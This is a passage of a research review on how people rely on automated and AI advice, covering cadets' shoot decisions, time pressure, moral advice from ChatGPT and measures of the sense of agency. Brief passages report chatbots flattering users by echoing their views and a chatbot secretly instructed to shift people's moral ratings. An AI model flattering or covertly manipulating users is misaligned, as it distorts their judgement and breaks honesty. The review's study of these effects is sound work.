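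Military training may explain why the cadets were harder to mislead, as Kahn and colleagues suggest, but the two groups also differed in other ways. The cadets got 77 percent of the practice rounds right. The civilians got 52 percent, which is close to guessing, and someone who is guessing loses nothing by switching. The cadets were still harder to mislead after a statistical adjustment for practice scores. However, the civilians took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and most of the civilians' countries were not represented among the cadets.

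Professional training doesn't always prevent automation bias. Van Zyl reports that in a randomised trial, physicians using an advanced language model for diagnosis showed significant automation bias even when the model was wrong.

Australian officer cadets, by contrast, hardly seemed to use the advice. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) gave 81 cadets the role of a gunner protecting colleagues from 500 metres away. Each cadet watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, in which a person appeared and produced either a weapon or a harmless object such as a camera, and chose whether to shoot or hold fire. The advice was a label shown from the start of the clip. Some clips had a correct label, some had a wrong one and some had none.

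The first 54 cadets saw clear footage. They decided correctly 78.6 percent of the time with correct labels, 75.9 percent with wrong labels and 78.2 percent with no labels. The researchers thought the clips might have been too easy, so they darkened and blurred them for another 27 cadets. This group decided correctly 69.4 percent of the time with correct labels, 72.2 percent with wrong labels and 66.7 percent with no labels. The labels had no significant effect in either group.

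The sample is too small to show that labels make no difference. A rough calculation that treats all the decisions as independent gives the difference in accuracy between correct and wrong labels a 95 percent margin of error of about 8 percentage points in clear footage and about 12 in blurred footage. Compared with wrong labels, correct ones might therefore have raised accuracy by as much as 11 points or lowered it by as much as 5 in clear footage. In blurred footage, they might have raised it by as much as 9 points or lowered it by as much as 15. The experiment would probably have missed a five-point effect, which would matter in a campaign with thousands of targets.

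The sample was large enough to rule out deference as strong as that in the drone experiments. If the cadets had followed labels as readily as the students followed the robot, their accuracy would have been more than 50 percentage points higher with correct labels than with wrong ones.

The cadets did need help with some clips. The researchers estimate that in clear footage, cadets made the correct decision about a person in military clothing 94 percent of the time when the person held a rifle, but only 32 percent of the time when the person held an oddly shaped camera, which means they shot most of the people holding the camera. Reliable labels could have prevented many of these mistakes. But the experimenters made many of the labels wrong on purpose. Many cadets said they stopped trusting the system once they noticed an error, and it makes sense to ignore labels that are wrong as often as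 they are right.

The cadets could also keep looking at the person while the label was on screen, whereas the students had to remember a photograph shown for 0.65 seconds. This may explain much of the difference in results, although the experiments differed in other ways too. An officer is more like the cadets if she has a live video and time to watch it, and more like the students if she has only seconds and can't open the file.

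### What time pressure adds

Hurried people switch to a machine's answer more often, but they aren't necessarily more willing to defer. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 people pairs of face photographs for two, five or ten seconds. After each pair disappeared, participants said whether both photographs showed the same person. They then saw the answer of a simulated facial recognition system, which they knew to be right 92.3 percent of the time, and answered again.

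Participants changed their answer for 17.7 percent of the pairs they saw for two seconds and 14.8 percent of those they saw for ten. But they also made more mistakes of their own when they had less time, so their answers differed more often from those of an accurate system. Their first answers were right about 63 percent of the time after two seconds and 68 percent after ten. If their errors were independent of the system's, they disagreed with it on about 39 percent of the two-second pairs and 35 percent of the ten-second pairs, and switched in about 45 percent and 42 percent of those disagreements. So more than half of the extra switching probably came from more frequent disagreement, and participants' willingness to switch when they disagreed hardly changed.

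Most of the switching was beneficial. The system's advice raised average accuracy from 65.3 to 78.9 percent, with the largest gain when people had two seconds. Accuracy would have reached 92.3 percent if people had always accepted the system's answer. In this experiment, people lost much more accuracy by rejecting right advice than by accepting wrong advice.

The result for wrong advice is less certain. Accuracy on the pairs that the system got wrong fell by 44 percent of its initial level with two seconds of viewing, 45 percent with five and 31 percent with ten. One would expect this pattern if time pressure increased automation bias, but the differences were not significant. The system made only two errors at each viewing time, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. An earlier version with easier faces also showed the expected overall pattern, but it was not significant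 either.

Time pressure may even improve decisions when the adviser is very reliable and people would otherwise ignore it. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes a 2009 study by Rice and Keller in which operators used a highly reliable aid. Operators with enough time tended to disregard the aid and did worse than it would have done alone. Those under time pressure followed it more and did at least as well as the aid.

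A study of airport luggage screening had a less favourable result. In *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, Rieger and Manzey (2020) gave people 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect X-ray images, with or without an automated aid. In one experiment, the advice came before people inspected the image, and the shorter limit worsened performance with or without the aid. In the other, the advice came afterwards, and the shorter limit worsened performance only for people without the aid. Time pressure did not improve overall performance in either experiment, and people with the aid mostly did worse than the aid alone. Whether advice comes before or after inspection may therefore matter to designers who want to protect people's own judgement.

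Other studies found more reliance under time pressure, with varying consequences. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. Their average alignment with the AI's advice, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.49 without time pressure to 0.55 with it, based on 280 estimates in each condition. This is a modest increase in deference, but the average cannot show whether people followed more wrong advice, more right advice or both.

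*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), which used a medical diagnosis task adapted for lay people, found that time pressure increased overreliance. It also found large differences between people. Only those who did not tend to over-rely on the AI were more accurate with its help than both the AI alone and people without it. Average results can therefore hide the difference between people who use advice well and people who accept too much of it.

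*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) compared time pressure with financial pressure. The researchers asked 302 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with AI advice. In the basic condition, participants earned 50 cents for each correct answer. In the second, they also lost 80 cents for each wrong answer. In the third, they earned the 50 cents only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds. Some participants saw only the AI's answer, and others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words or a paragraph written by ChatGPT.

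The threat of losing money made people more careful. They took 40 percent longer over their first answer and 10 percent longer to consider the advice, but their accuracy changed little. The time limit lowered accuracy. People with the limit finished in about 20 seconds on average, compared with 30 in the basic condition, which was faster than the limit required. One participant wrote of the timed reviews, "I ended up relying on the AI's decision and just went with it."

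Haduong and Smith conclude that the time limit made people rely more on the AI, but their results don't quite fit. If people had deferred more, they would have accepted more right advice as well as more wrong advice. Among those who saw explanations, the time limit made people more likely to accept wrong advice and less likely to accept right advice. This looks more like poorer judgement about when to defer than a general increase in deference. In the statistical models, pressure reliably affected accuracy but not people's reliance on either right or wrong advice.

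The reviews were also an odd test of deference, because people who switched to the AI's answer lost little accuracy on average. People can usually spot fake reviews only about 55 percent of the time, and the experimenters chose cases in which the AI was right half the time. An expert who switched in the same way would lose much more accuracy.

Together, these experiments make it likely that people use automated advice more under time pressure. The evidence that they accept more wrong advice is weaker, and in a Belgian experiment on moral decisions, time pressure didn't make people follow wrong advice more often.

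### Why hurried people might defer more

One possible reason is that people with an aid check less. A screener may look at part of an image, see nothing that contradicts the aid and stop. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, measured this directly by having participants uncover the X-ray with the mouse, which let the researchers record how much of it they had seen before they decided. Hua and colleagues describe another experiment, on medical X-rays, in which people searched less when they had both an aid and a tight time limit. This fits the explanation, but people with less time would search less even without an aid, so a test of it has to compare people with and without an aid under the same time limit.

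However, less checking of the advice can't explain the face-matching result. The photographs were gone by the time the system's answer appeared, so participants couldn't check the advice against them in any condition. Participants also had unlimited time to respond, so the shorter viewing time could only affect what they remembered and how sure they were of it.

Lower confidence is therefore another possible explanation. In the face-matching experiment, participants rated each first answer as a guess, probably right or definitely right. When the system was right, they switched on 30 percent of the pairs where they had guessed, 16 percent where they had said "probably" and 7 percent where they had said "definitely". When the system was wrong, the rates were almost the same, at 33, 15 and 7 percent. The students in the drone experiment also mostly gave up answers they were unsure of. Giving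 up unsure answers is sensible if confidence is a good guide to accuracy. In the face-matching task it was a fair guide, as first answers were right 57 percent of the time when people guessed and 74 percent when they said "definitely".

These figures show which answers people give up, but not why time pressure makes them switch more. If lower confidence were the reason, time pressure would have to reduce confidence, but Hua and colleagues found that confidence was similar at all three viewing times. In the tumour-cell experiment, confidence was 3.65 out of 5 without time pressure and 3.63 with it, although reliance on the AI rose. Neither experiment varied confidence directly. A blurred photograph might make someone both less confident and more likely to be wrong, and she might then switch because of what she saw rather than because she felt less confident.

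Workload could increase deference even when people have the same evidence and confidence. Accepting a recommendation takes less effort than working out an answer, and saving effort matters more to someone who has several other things to do. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft studied whether time pressure increases workload and makes people use advice less accurately, and whether making the automation's reasoning more visible reduces these effects. Their participants managed uninhabited vehicles in a simulation.

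In a simulation described by Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, planners matched missiles to missions, and the time requirements changed towards the end. The planners then used the automation significantly more often, but did not significantly change how they solved the problem. This fits the workload explanation, since people under pressure made more use of a tool that saved them effort. It is weaker evidence about deference, because a planner can ask for a computer's solution many times and still reject it.

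Holbrook and colleagues suggest that workload might also matter because people may need mental effort to stop themselves from treating a machine as a person, and a demanding situation leaves less effort to spare. A tired or frightened soldier might then trust a targeting system as she would trust a comrade. Nobody has shown this for AI advice under stress, and the drone experiments give little reason to expect a large effect, because people followed the machine with the text box almost as often as the talking humanoid.

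### Acute stress itself

All of this evidence comes from people who had less time, more at stake or a harder task. Experiments that induce acute stress before offering AI advice seem very rare, if any exist. Haduong and Smith call the influence of stress on AI-assisted decisions "an understudied factor". Holbrook and colleagues say their task was not particularly stressful, even though participants had to imagine killing children by mistake.

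Some researchers have studied other changes in the state of the person who receives the advice, such as sleep loss. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids in States of Sleep Loss*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2011) noted that earlier work had paid little attention to such changes. But sleep loss differs from acute stress, and either can occur without the other. A radiologist at the end of a night shift, for example, may be tired but calm.

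The known effects of stress on thinking don't all suggest that it increases deference. When stress impairs an officer's working memory, she will probably make more mistakes. She will then disagree with an accurate system more often, and have better reason to follow it. But she may also accept more of its errors, because it will be harder for her to check its answer against the intelligence file.

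Stress also reduces cognitive flexibility, so an officer who has already decided that a man is a militant might keep to her answer when the system contradicts her. That would make her less deferential, and possibly more prone to algorithm aversion. But if she sees the system's recommendation before she judges the case herself, the same rigidity could make her more deferential, because the recommendation may become her first impression, which she may find hard to give up.

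The effect of stress may also depend on a decision-maker's habits. If she has approved hundreds of AI recommendations without finding an error, stress may make her more likely to approve the next one. But if she has practised checking the file every time, stress may help her keep doing so.

The effect of stress may also depend on what the advice recommends. Some stressed people in the dilemma experiments showed a stronger preference for inaction. If officers react in the same way, stress would make them less likely to follow a recommendation to strike and more likely to follow one to hold fire. An experimenter who tested only recommendations to strike might then mistake reluctance to act for distrust of machines.

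## Whether AI advice changes moral judgements

Most of the advice in those experiments was about facts, such as whether an aircraft was hostile or whether two photographs showed the same face. AI systems can also recommend what to do. Telling someone that a man has a rifle is factual advice, but telling them to fire at him although his children are in the house is moral advice, because it implies that killing him is worth the danger to the children.

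Factual advice can change a moral decision without changing anyone's moral view. Suppose an officer believes that she may fire only at armed men. If a system identifies a man as armed and she fires, she has applied the rule she already had. If the system was wrong, she made a factual mistake, but her view of when killing is allowed has not changed. But if the system recommends firing at a man she knows is unarmed and she does so, she has either given up her rule or broken it.

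Many real recommendations are partly factual and partly moral. The label "militant" sounds factual, but someone had to decide how many suspicious characteristics make a man a militant. A ranked list of strikes depends on someone's choice of what to count and how much weight to give it. An officer who takes the top option accepts that choice, perhaps without knowing what it was.

Moral advice is also harder to evaluate than factual advice. An officer can work out when to trust a system's identifications if she knows how often it has been right. To give her a similar figure for moral recommendations, someone would first have to settle which moral answers are right.

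Someone who changes her answer after moral advice may have changed her reasoning, by noticing a consideration she had missed or giving a familiar one more weight. She may instead have taken the adviser's word, used the advice to settle a question she was torn on, or given the answer she thought the experimenter wanted. Researchers can't tell which of these happened from a single answer, so they have varied the reasons given with the advice, reversed the advice, compared public answers with private ones, and asked people again weeks later.

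### The first experiments with ChatGPT

For *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked ChatGPT in December 2022, two weeks after its release, whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five. Some answers favoured the sacrifice and others opposed it, although the questions differed only in wording. The researchers then showed each of 1,851 American participants one of these answers, along with either the switch or the footbridge version of the trolley dilemma. Some participants read that the answer came from ChatGPT, and others that it came from a "moral advisor".

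Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl report in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) that, in the footbridge dilemma, 63 percent of people thought it right to push the man when ChatGPT's answer favoured it, and 25 percent when it did not. When the answer was attributed to a moral adviser, the figures were 72 and 17 percent. In both cases, the majority view depended on which of two contradictory answers people saw.

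When the researchers asked participants whether they would have made the same judgement without the advice, 80 percent said yes. Many of them must have been wrong. The researchers assigned the advice at random, so both groups should have given similar answers about how they would have judged without it. Those answers differed between the groups about as much as their actual judgements did, except in the footbridge dilemma with the moral adviser, where the difference was smaller. A smaller share, 67 percent, thought that other participants would have made the same judgement without advice.

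The experiment probably overstates the effect. Krügel and colleagues analysed only the 767 people who could later say what the advice had been and who had given it. People who follow advice may remember it better than people who ignore it, in which case the analysis left out many people the advice didn't affect. The experiment also had no group without advice, so it could compare the two kinds of advice but couldn't measure how much each one changed people's judgements.

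### Human and AI advisers compared

In later experiments too, people followed moral advice from an AI about as much as the same advice from a human. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, gave 189 people in Britain six everyday dilemmas. In one, someone has promised to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then learns it would fetch $300 online. With each dilemma, participants read four sentences of advice, written by GPT-4o, that favoured either the selfish or the altruistic option. Some participants believed the advice came from ChatGPT, and others believed it came from a man with a doctorate in philosophy.

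Participants answered on a 100-point scale from selfish to altruistic. Those who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than those who read altruistic advice, and it made no significant difference whether the advice was attributed to the philosopher or to ChatGPT. Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable, at 58 out of 100 against 51 for ChatGPT, but didn't follow his advice more. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) describes a similar pattern among 6,896 people in 12 countries, who trusted human advisers more but still moved their judgements towards the AI's advice.

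In the doctoral dissertation *What Should (A)I Do?*, Wolff (2026) compared AI and human advisers in four studies and found no meaningful difference between the two in any of them. In the first study, 1,168 people, mostly German students, judged nine problems that ranged from non-moral choices to dilemmas like the footbridge case. Some received advice from a supposed AI, some from a supposed human expert, and a control group received none. Deontological advice reliably increased deontological choices, while utilitarian advice had little effect.

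In the second study, which used twenty everyday dilemmas, both selfish and altruistic advice changed decisions. Whether the dilemma involved someone close, such as a friend, or a stranger mattered somewhat, but this didn't favour either kind of adviser. In the third, participants saw advice from an AI and a human side by side, and mostly followed advice the two agreed on. When the advisers disagreed, participants' choices depended on what each recommended and how helpful the advice seemed, and they showed no general preference for the human or the AI.

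The fourth study used the judge-advisor design. People changed their decisions much more often when the advice opposed their first choice, especially if that choice had been utilitarian or the dilemma was an everyday one. People who found the advice helpful were more likely to change their decisions. This doesn't show that finding it helpful caused the change, because people may call advice helpful because they followed it.

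The weak effect of utilitarian advice in Wolff's first study is hard to reconcile with the ChatGPT experiments, where 63 percent of people accepted pushing the man after advice in favour, though most people reject it without advice. The results may differ partly because the ChatGPT experiments excluded people who couldn't recall the advice. Each participant also judged only one dilemma, so the advice may have stood out more than it did among the nine in Wolff's study. Since Wolff had a control group and kept people who might have ignored the advice, his estimate probably better shows how far utilitarian advice moves people. The 12-country study also found that people moved more towards deontological advice than utilitarian advice.

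### What reasons add

If advice changes people's reasoning, good reasons should make it more persuasive. In their 2025 experiment, Krügel and colleagues gave 1,269 Americans the footbridge dilemma with one of ChatGPT's old answers. Some saw the full answer, and others saw only the sentence with the recommendation. The table gives the percentage who then thought it right to push the man.

| Supposed adviser | Argument included? | Advice to push | Advice not to push |
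| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% |
| Moral adviser | Yes | 75% | 18% |
| Moral adviser | No | 78% | 19% |

The arguments made no significant difference for either adviser, although people rated advice with an argument as more plausible. Krügel and colleagues suggest that dilemmas are unpleasant, that any advice offers an easy way out, and that people justify their choice afterwards. As evidence, they point out that people who followed the advice rated the same words as more plausible when they thought the advice came from ChatGPT, even though they gave ChatGPT less moral authority. In their view, people who couldn't justify their choice by the adviser's authority pointed to the quality of the advice instead. That is possible, but people may also have expected little from a chatbot in 2023 and been surprised by how good the advice was.

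Landes and colleagues also tested whether an adviser's record and the quality of its reasons affect how much it persuades people. In their second study, 490 people first asked a chatbot called AdviceAI for help with problems of their own choosing. For half of them, the researchers had instructed it to give useless advice. For example, it recommended daily interpretive dance and three kinds of potted plant to a participant whose teammates weren't doing their share. People rated the useless version at −33 on a scale from −50 to 50 and the good version at 38. Both versions then gave the same advice about a moral dilemma, and people followed it equally, even though they distrusted the version that had given useless advice.

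In the third study, 663 people received selfish advice from the good version of AdviceAI. One group read sensible reasons, such as what the extra $100 could buy. Another read a bare recommendation followed by a neutral summary of the dilemma. The last group read absurd reasons, including that laptops may become sentient and feel underappreciated if sold too cheaply. The bare recommendation made answers 7 points more selfish. The absurd reasons backfired, making answers 7 points more altruistic. Sensible reasons were not significantly more persuasive than the bare recommendation.

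Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to any advice that "seems good enough". In their account, people check the advice for obvious faults and, if they find none, give weight to the recommendation itself. The backfiring, which the researchers hadn't predicted, supports this conclusion.

The evidence that sensible reasons add nothing is weaker. The published figures imply that advice with sensible reasons moved people by about 10 points, compared with 7 for the bare recommendation. By a rough calculation, the margin of error on that difference is about 4 points. The reasons may therefore have added nothing or doubled the effect.

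People in both experiments also already knew the reasons they were given. Anyone who reads the footbridge dilemma knows that five lives are more than one, and the neutral summary of the laptop dilemma mentioned the $300 offer. These experiments show that spelling out an obvious reason adds little. People might respond differently to a reason they hadn't thought of, such as the uncle having already turned down another laptop because of the promise.

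In a third experiment, giving reasons with the advice did make a difference. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) adapted Solomon Asch's studies, in which people gave plainly wrong answers about the lengths of lines after hearing a group give them. The 165 participants, in Russia, judged 18 moral dilemmas. Some were on a video call with six actors who all gave the same answer. Others heard a robotic voice, supposedly an AI, which gave either an answer alone or an answer with a sentence or two of moral justification. A control group heard no answers. In 12 of the dilemmas, the actors and the AI gave answers that most people would reject.

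Venerina and colleagues scored conformity on an index where lower numbers mean more conformity. The average was 1.12 with the human majority, 1.23 with the AI that gave reasons and 1.56 with the AI that didn't. The difference between the human majority and the AI with reasons was not significant, but with about 40 people in each group, the true difference could be as large as the one between the two AIs. The description of the index is also confusing, because it treats closeness to the control group's usual answers as conformity. The researchers probably meant closeness to the opposite answers, and their follow-up interviews support this reading. People who had heard only the AI's answers tended to dismiss it as badly trained, while some who had heard its reasons thought it knew more about morality than they did.

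Participants also wrote their answers down privately. In the human-majority group, 56 percent of spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with 2.6 percent when the AI gave reasons and 0.8 percent when it didn't. Venerina and colleagues infer that people went along with the group aloud without changing their minds, whereas the AI's reasons changed what they thought. The better evidence for this is that people who heard reasons both moved towards the AI's view and wrote down what they had said. Consistency alone is weaker evidence, because people who heard the AI without reasons were the most consistent but the least influenced. One participant who heard reasons recalled thinking an act was categorically wrong until the AI pointed out that everyone involved had been in the same position.

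These results may be consistent if reasons matter most when the advice would otherwise look like a mistake. Many people already find pushing the man or selling the laptop online defensible, so a recommendation to do either seems good enough without reasons. A recommendation that most people reject doesn't seem good enough unless something makes it look carefully considered. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. An experiment could test it by giving the same people acceptable and shocking recommendations, each with and without reasons.

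### Cadets who changed their answers twice

The participants in these experiments had just met their adviser. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) studied 62 American military cadets who had each worked with an adviser for three months in simulated command exercises. The adviser was a humanoid robot for 41 cadets and a person for the other 21. Both kinds of adviser helped with tasks such as gathering intelligence and checking targets.

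Afterwards, the cadets faced a hypothetical war dilemma with five options, ranging from one in which all the soldiers die and all the civilians live (about 6 million deaths) to one in which all the civilians die and all the soldiers live (about 4 million). The cadets first chose without advice. Their adviser then recommended in writing that they minimise total deaths, which favoured sacrificing the civilians, and they chose again. Finally, the same adviser recommended minimising civilian deaths, and they chose a third time.

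After the first recommendation, 30 of the 62 cadets shifted their judgements. After the opposite recommendation, 28 of those 30 shifted again. The proportion who shifted at first was almost the same with the robot adviser (20 of 41) as with the human one (10 of 21), but with groups this small, the study could have missed a difference of 25 percentage points. It is also unclear how much the three months mattered. One cadet with a human adviser wrote that they couldn't remember who the adviser was.

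The second shift did more than return the cadets to their own views. Of the 30 who had moved, only 16 ended exactly where they began. Across the whole group, 19 cadets finished more protective of civilians than they had started, and only one finished less protective. About six of the 32 cadets who had resisted the first recommendation moved after the second. Some of the others had already chosen to save all the civilians, so they could not move further.

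All the cadets received the two recommendations in the same order, which makes the second shift hard to interpret. Most had leaned towards protecting civilians from the start, so the second recommendation also gave those who had changed their answers a reason to change back. If it had come first, fewer cadets might have changed their answers twice. The study also had no group that answered three times without advice, so some cadets may have changed their answers because the repeated question made them think again, or because they looked more closely at the numbers.

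The cadets may also have been complying with the researchers. They took part as students on a military course, at an institution where people learn to follow instructions. They answered the same question three times, with a new recommendation before each repeat, and could easily have guessed that their answers were supposed to change. One wrote, "I adjusted my answer to follow the SIEMA's request of minimizing death", using the researchers' name for the adviser. The word "request" suggests that this cadet saw the advice as something to obey.

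Compliance can't easily explain the cadets who refused. About half didn't move after the first recommendation, and many of them wrote that soldiers had signed up to fight and civilians hadn't. Another cadet moved only part of the way, because choosing to kill only civilians "would make me a monster". Tossell and colleagues add that cadets said outright that they were just following the adviser in at most 8 percent of the explanations. That is weak evidence, since the early ChatGPT experiment showed that people are poor judges of how much advice influences them. It would help to add two groups, one that receives the recommendations in reverse order and one that receives only a neutral instruction to think again.

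### Advice that people may want to hear

A wish to please the experimenter is less likely to explain the results of an experiment in which people could earn more by lying. In *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023) had 1,817 people roll a die in private and report the result. A report of 1 earned £0.50, a report of 6 earned £3, and nobody could check. Before rolling, most participants read advice that encouraged either honesty or lying. Some of the advice came from other people, who had an incentive to make it persuasive, and some came from GPT-J, an older language model that the researchers had trained on the human advice.

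Honest reports would average 3.5. People without advice averaged 3.98, so some were already lying. AI advice to lie raised the average to 4.59, more than doubling the excess over 3.5. With AI advice to be honest, the average was 4.00, about the same as with no advice. Human advice gave almost identical results, and so did AI advice when people knew its source. If people had just wanted to do what the experimenter seemed to suggest, the advice to be honest should have worked too, since the average had room to fall.

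People who had read advice to lie rated lying in the game as more justifiable than people who had read advice to be honest (41 versus 28 out of 100). They may have changed their view of lying, but 41 is still on the disapproving side of the scale. They also gave the rating after reporting their roll, so some may have been excusing what they had just done. The simplest explanation is that people took the advice as permission to do something they were already tempted to do. The second study by Landes and colleagues is consistent with this, as answers changed by an average of 22 points after selfish advice and 15 after altruistic advice. However, people's first answers to these dilemmas tend to be altruistic, which leaves more room to move in the selfish direction.

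This matters for chatbots that flatter their users, because they tend to recommend whatever the user already seems to favour. None of the experiments in this section tested that, since the researchers either fixed the advice beforehand or set it against the participant's view. The die game suggests that agreement could weaken a scruple that was holding someone back. In the earlier drone experiments, people also became more confident when a robot agreed with them, so flattery might do more to make people surer of a moral judgement than to change it.

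Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, reports that large language models tend to favour inaction in moral dilemmas and to answer "no" more often than "yes". The wording of a question could therefore decide the advice. A nurse might get a "no" whether they ask "Should I report my colleague?" or "Should I keep quiet?" The preference for inaction may be especially unhelpful to people under stress, who sometimes lean towards inaction already.

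These biases can also change when a company updates its model. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next. If hospital staff consulted ChatGPT on a difficult case, an update could change the advice they got without anyone at the hospital having decided that it should.

### A new moral view, or a way out of a dilemma

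If people adopt an adviser's moral view, the change should last, carry over to similar cases and persist despite contrary advice. If they use advice only to settle a question they are torn about, the next recommendation should sway them just as easily.

The evidence on single recommendations mostly favours the second account. Cadets whose judgements had shifted one way shifted back within the same session. In the footbridge experiment, a recommendation influenced people as much without an argument as with one, and people followed AdviceAI even after it had given them useless advice. Wolff found that advice made the most difficult dilemmas feel easier, as one would expect if it relieved people of a conflict. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) reports two studies with 1,925 people. Participants who were more afraid of making a wrong decision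 followed advice more, whether it came from ChatGPT or an expert. Participants' trust in AI was unrelated to how much they followed the advice.

Conversations may have a more lasting effect. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Participants then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings, and four with one that avoided moral questions. When the first chatbot argued for leniency, ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0. It also tried to make 26 of the participants stricter about some acts, and their ratings of those acts rose from 3.2 to 4.4. Both changes remained two weeks later, while ratings of the other acts hardly moved.

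That is hard to explain as a momentary cue, but it could partly reflect chance. The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to move that way anyway when people repeat them, because some were extreme partly by chance. The comparison acts might not reveal this drift, since their average mixed high and low ratings, and falls in some could cancel rises in others. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this explanation out. A clearer test would have the chatbot push some ratings away from the middle.

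It therefore seems likely that a single recommendation often gives people a way out of a hard decision, and that a discussion can sometimes change what they think. The two can overlap, since someone who accepts advice because she is torn may later remember the conclusion as her own, as most people did in the first ChatGPT experiment, and then defend it. None of these experiments tested whether people applied the adviser's view to a new case, which would be the best evidence that they had adopted it. Experiments also cannot show whether deferring on a moral question is itself a fault.

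These findings come almost entirely from calm people with nothing at stake. Only Leib and colleagues attached real consequences to the moral choice, and those were small. They paid one participant in ten, so reporting a 6 instead of a 1 earned participants 25 pence more on average. None of the experiments induced acute stress, and only the Belgian experiment mentioned earlier used time pressure. Venerina and colleagues measured mood, which worsened slightly in every group, including the one that heard no advice. The cadets made their choices after a realistic exercise, but nobody measured how stressed they were, and they knew that no one would die.

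If people use advice mainly when they are torn, stress could increase the effect of advice by making dilemmas harder to think through. But Ikeda found that advice had less influence on decisions driven by negative emotions, which stress seems to strengthen. Even calm people followed advice against causing harm more readily than advice to cause it, both in Wolff's dilemmas and across the 12 countries. If stress makes people more reluctant to act, it could widen that gap.

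## Sense of agency and felt responsibility

AI advice may change how people experience a decision even when it doesn't change what they decide. Psychologists have mostly studied two parts of that experience: the sense of agency, which is the feeling of having caused and controlled what happened, and felt responsibility.

A person can have a sense of agency without feeling responsible, or feel responsible without a sense of agency. A nurse who injects a drug on a doctor's instructions feels herself push the plunger, so she has a strong sense of agency. If the dose kills the patient, she may still say that the doctor was responsible. The doctor may feel entirely responsible, even though he was asleep at home when she gave the injection.

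### How researchers measure the two feelings

Researchers measure felt responsibility by asking participants to rate it, for example as a percentage or on a scale from −100 to 100. They can also ask how strongly participants felt that they caused something. But people tend to claim more responsibility for good outcomes than for bad ones, and they may give whatever answer sounds respectable. Wen, Kuroki and Asama (2019), in *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation*, add that people who notice several conditions in an experiment tend to rate each one differently, even if they felt the same in all of them. Participants will almost certainly notice if they have an AI in one block and not in the next.

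The sense of agency is especially hard to report, because people are barely aware of it while they act. *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?* describes it as "phenomenologically thin". Many researchers therefore prefer an indirect measure, intentional binding, which is the tendency to perceive a voluntary act and its effect as closer together in time than they were.

In the original method, the participant watches a clock hand that goes round once every 2.56 seconds, and completes four kinds of trial:

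1. She presses a key when she likes, nothing follows, and she reports where the hand was when she pressed.
2. She hears a tone at a random moment and reports where the hand was when it sounded.
3. She presses the key, a tone follows 250 milliseconds later, and she reports the time of the press.
4. She does the same again, but reports the time of the tone.

Suppose a participant judges that her key presses happen 10 milliseconds later when a tone follows than when nothing does, and that the tones happen 40 milliseconds earlier when she causes them than when she doesn't. The gap she perceives between key press and tone has then shrunk by 50 milliseconds, from 250 to 200. Researchers take more shrinkage as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

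Experiments with AI mostly use a simpler version of the binding test. The participant presses a key, hears a tone after 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds, and estimates the gap. Researchers interpret a shorter estimate as more agency. Because single estimates are very noisy, researchers have to average many of them, so they can't use the test to measure how much agency an officer felt during one strike.

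### What binding measures

The term "intentional binding" implies that intention makes an action and its outcome seem closer together in time, but many researchers now doubt that intention is the cause. Their main alternative explanation is that any two events seem closer together when people believe one caused the other.

In *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action*, Suzuki, Lush and colleagues (2019) used virtual reality to have participants press a button, watch a virtual hand press it, or see the button move by itself. Binding was equally strong whether participants pressed the button or watched the hand press it, but they reported more agency when they pressed it themselves.

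Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024), in *Intentional binding*, tried to repeat this with 26 people and got a different result. On average, people estimated the delay at 271 milliseconds when they pressed the button, 308 when it moved by itself and 335 when the virtual hand pressed it. They grouped trials with the same delay together, because mixing delays pulls people's estimates towards the middle, which can hide a difference. But they also found more binding for real presses when they mixed the delays, and a direct replication didn't reproduce the original finding either.

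A voluntary act therefore probably adds something to binding, but what it adds may not be agency. Gutzeit, Weller and colleagues (2023), in *Intentional Binding*, point out that participants in such comparisons move in one condition and sit still in the other, and movement alone can distort the perception of time. In their experiment, participants pressed a key in both conditions, and a symbol on the screen changed colour shortly afterwards. In one condition, the symbols had been changing colour all along, so the last change seemed likely to have happened anyway. Participants felt responsible for the change only in the other condition, but binding was the same in both.

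That experiment resembles the use of AI advice more closely than the virtual-reality experiments do. An officer presses the same key with or without a recommendation, so the advice can change only how much the result feels like her own doing. If that feeling doesn't affect binding, a study could find no change in binding even though the advice had weakened her sense of agency.

Other findings also suggest that binding doesn't always match the feeling it is supposed to measure. Dewey and Knoblich (2014), in *Do Implicit and Explicit Measures of the Sense of Agency*, found that people with stronger binding didn't report more agency than others. *Intentional binding decreases during learning* reports that binding weakens as people learn, yet people who perform better usually report more agency. It is safest to treat binding as a measure of how close together in time people perceive an act and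 its effect, which sometimes changes along with their sense of agency.
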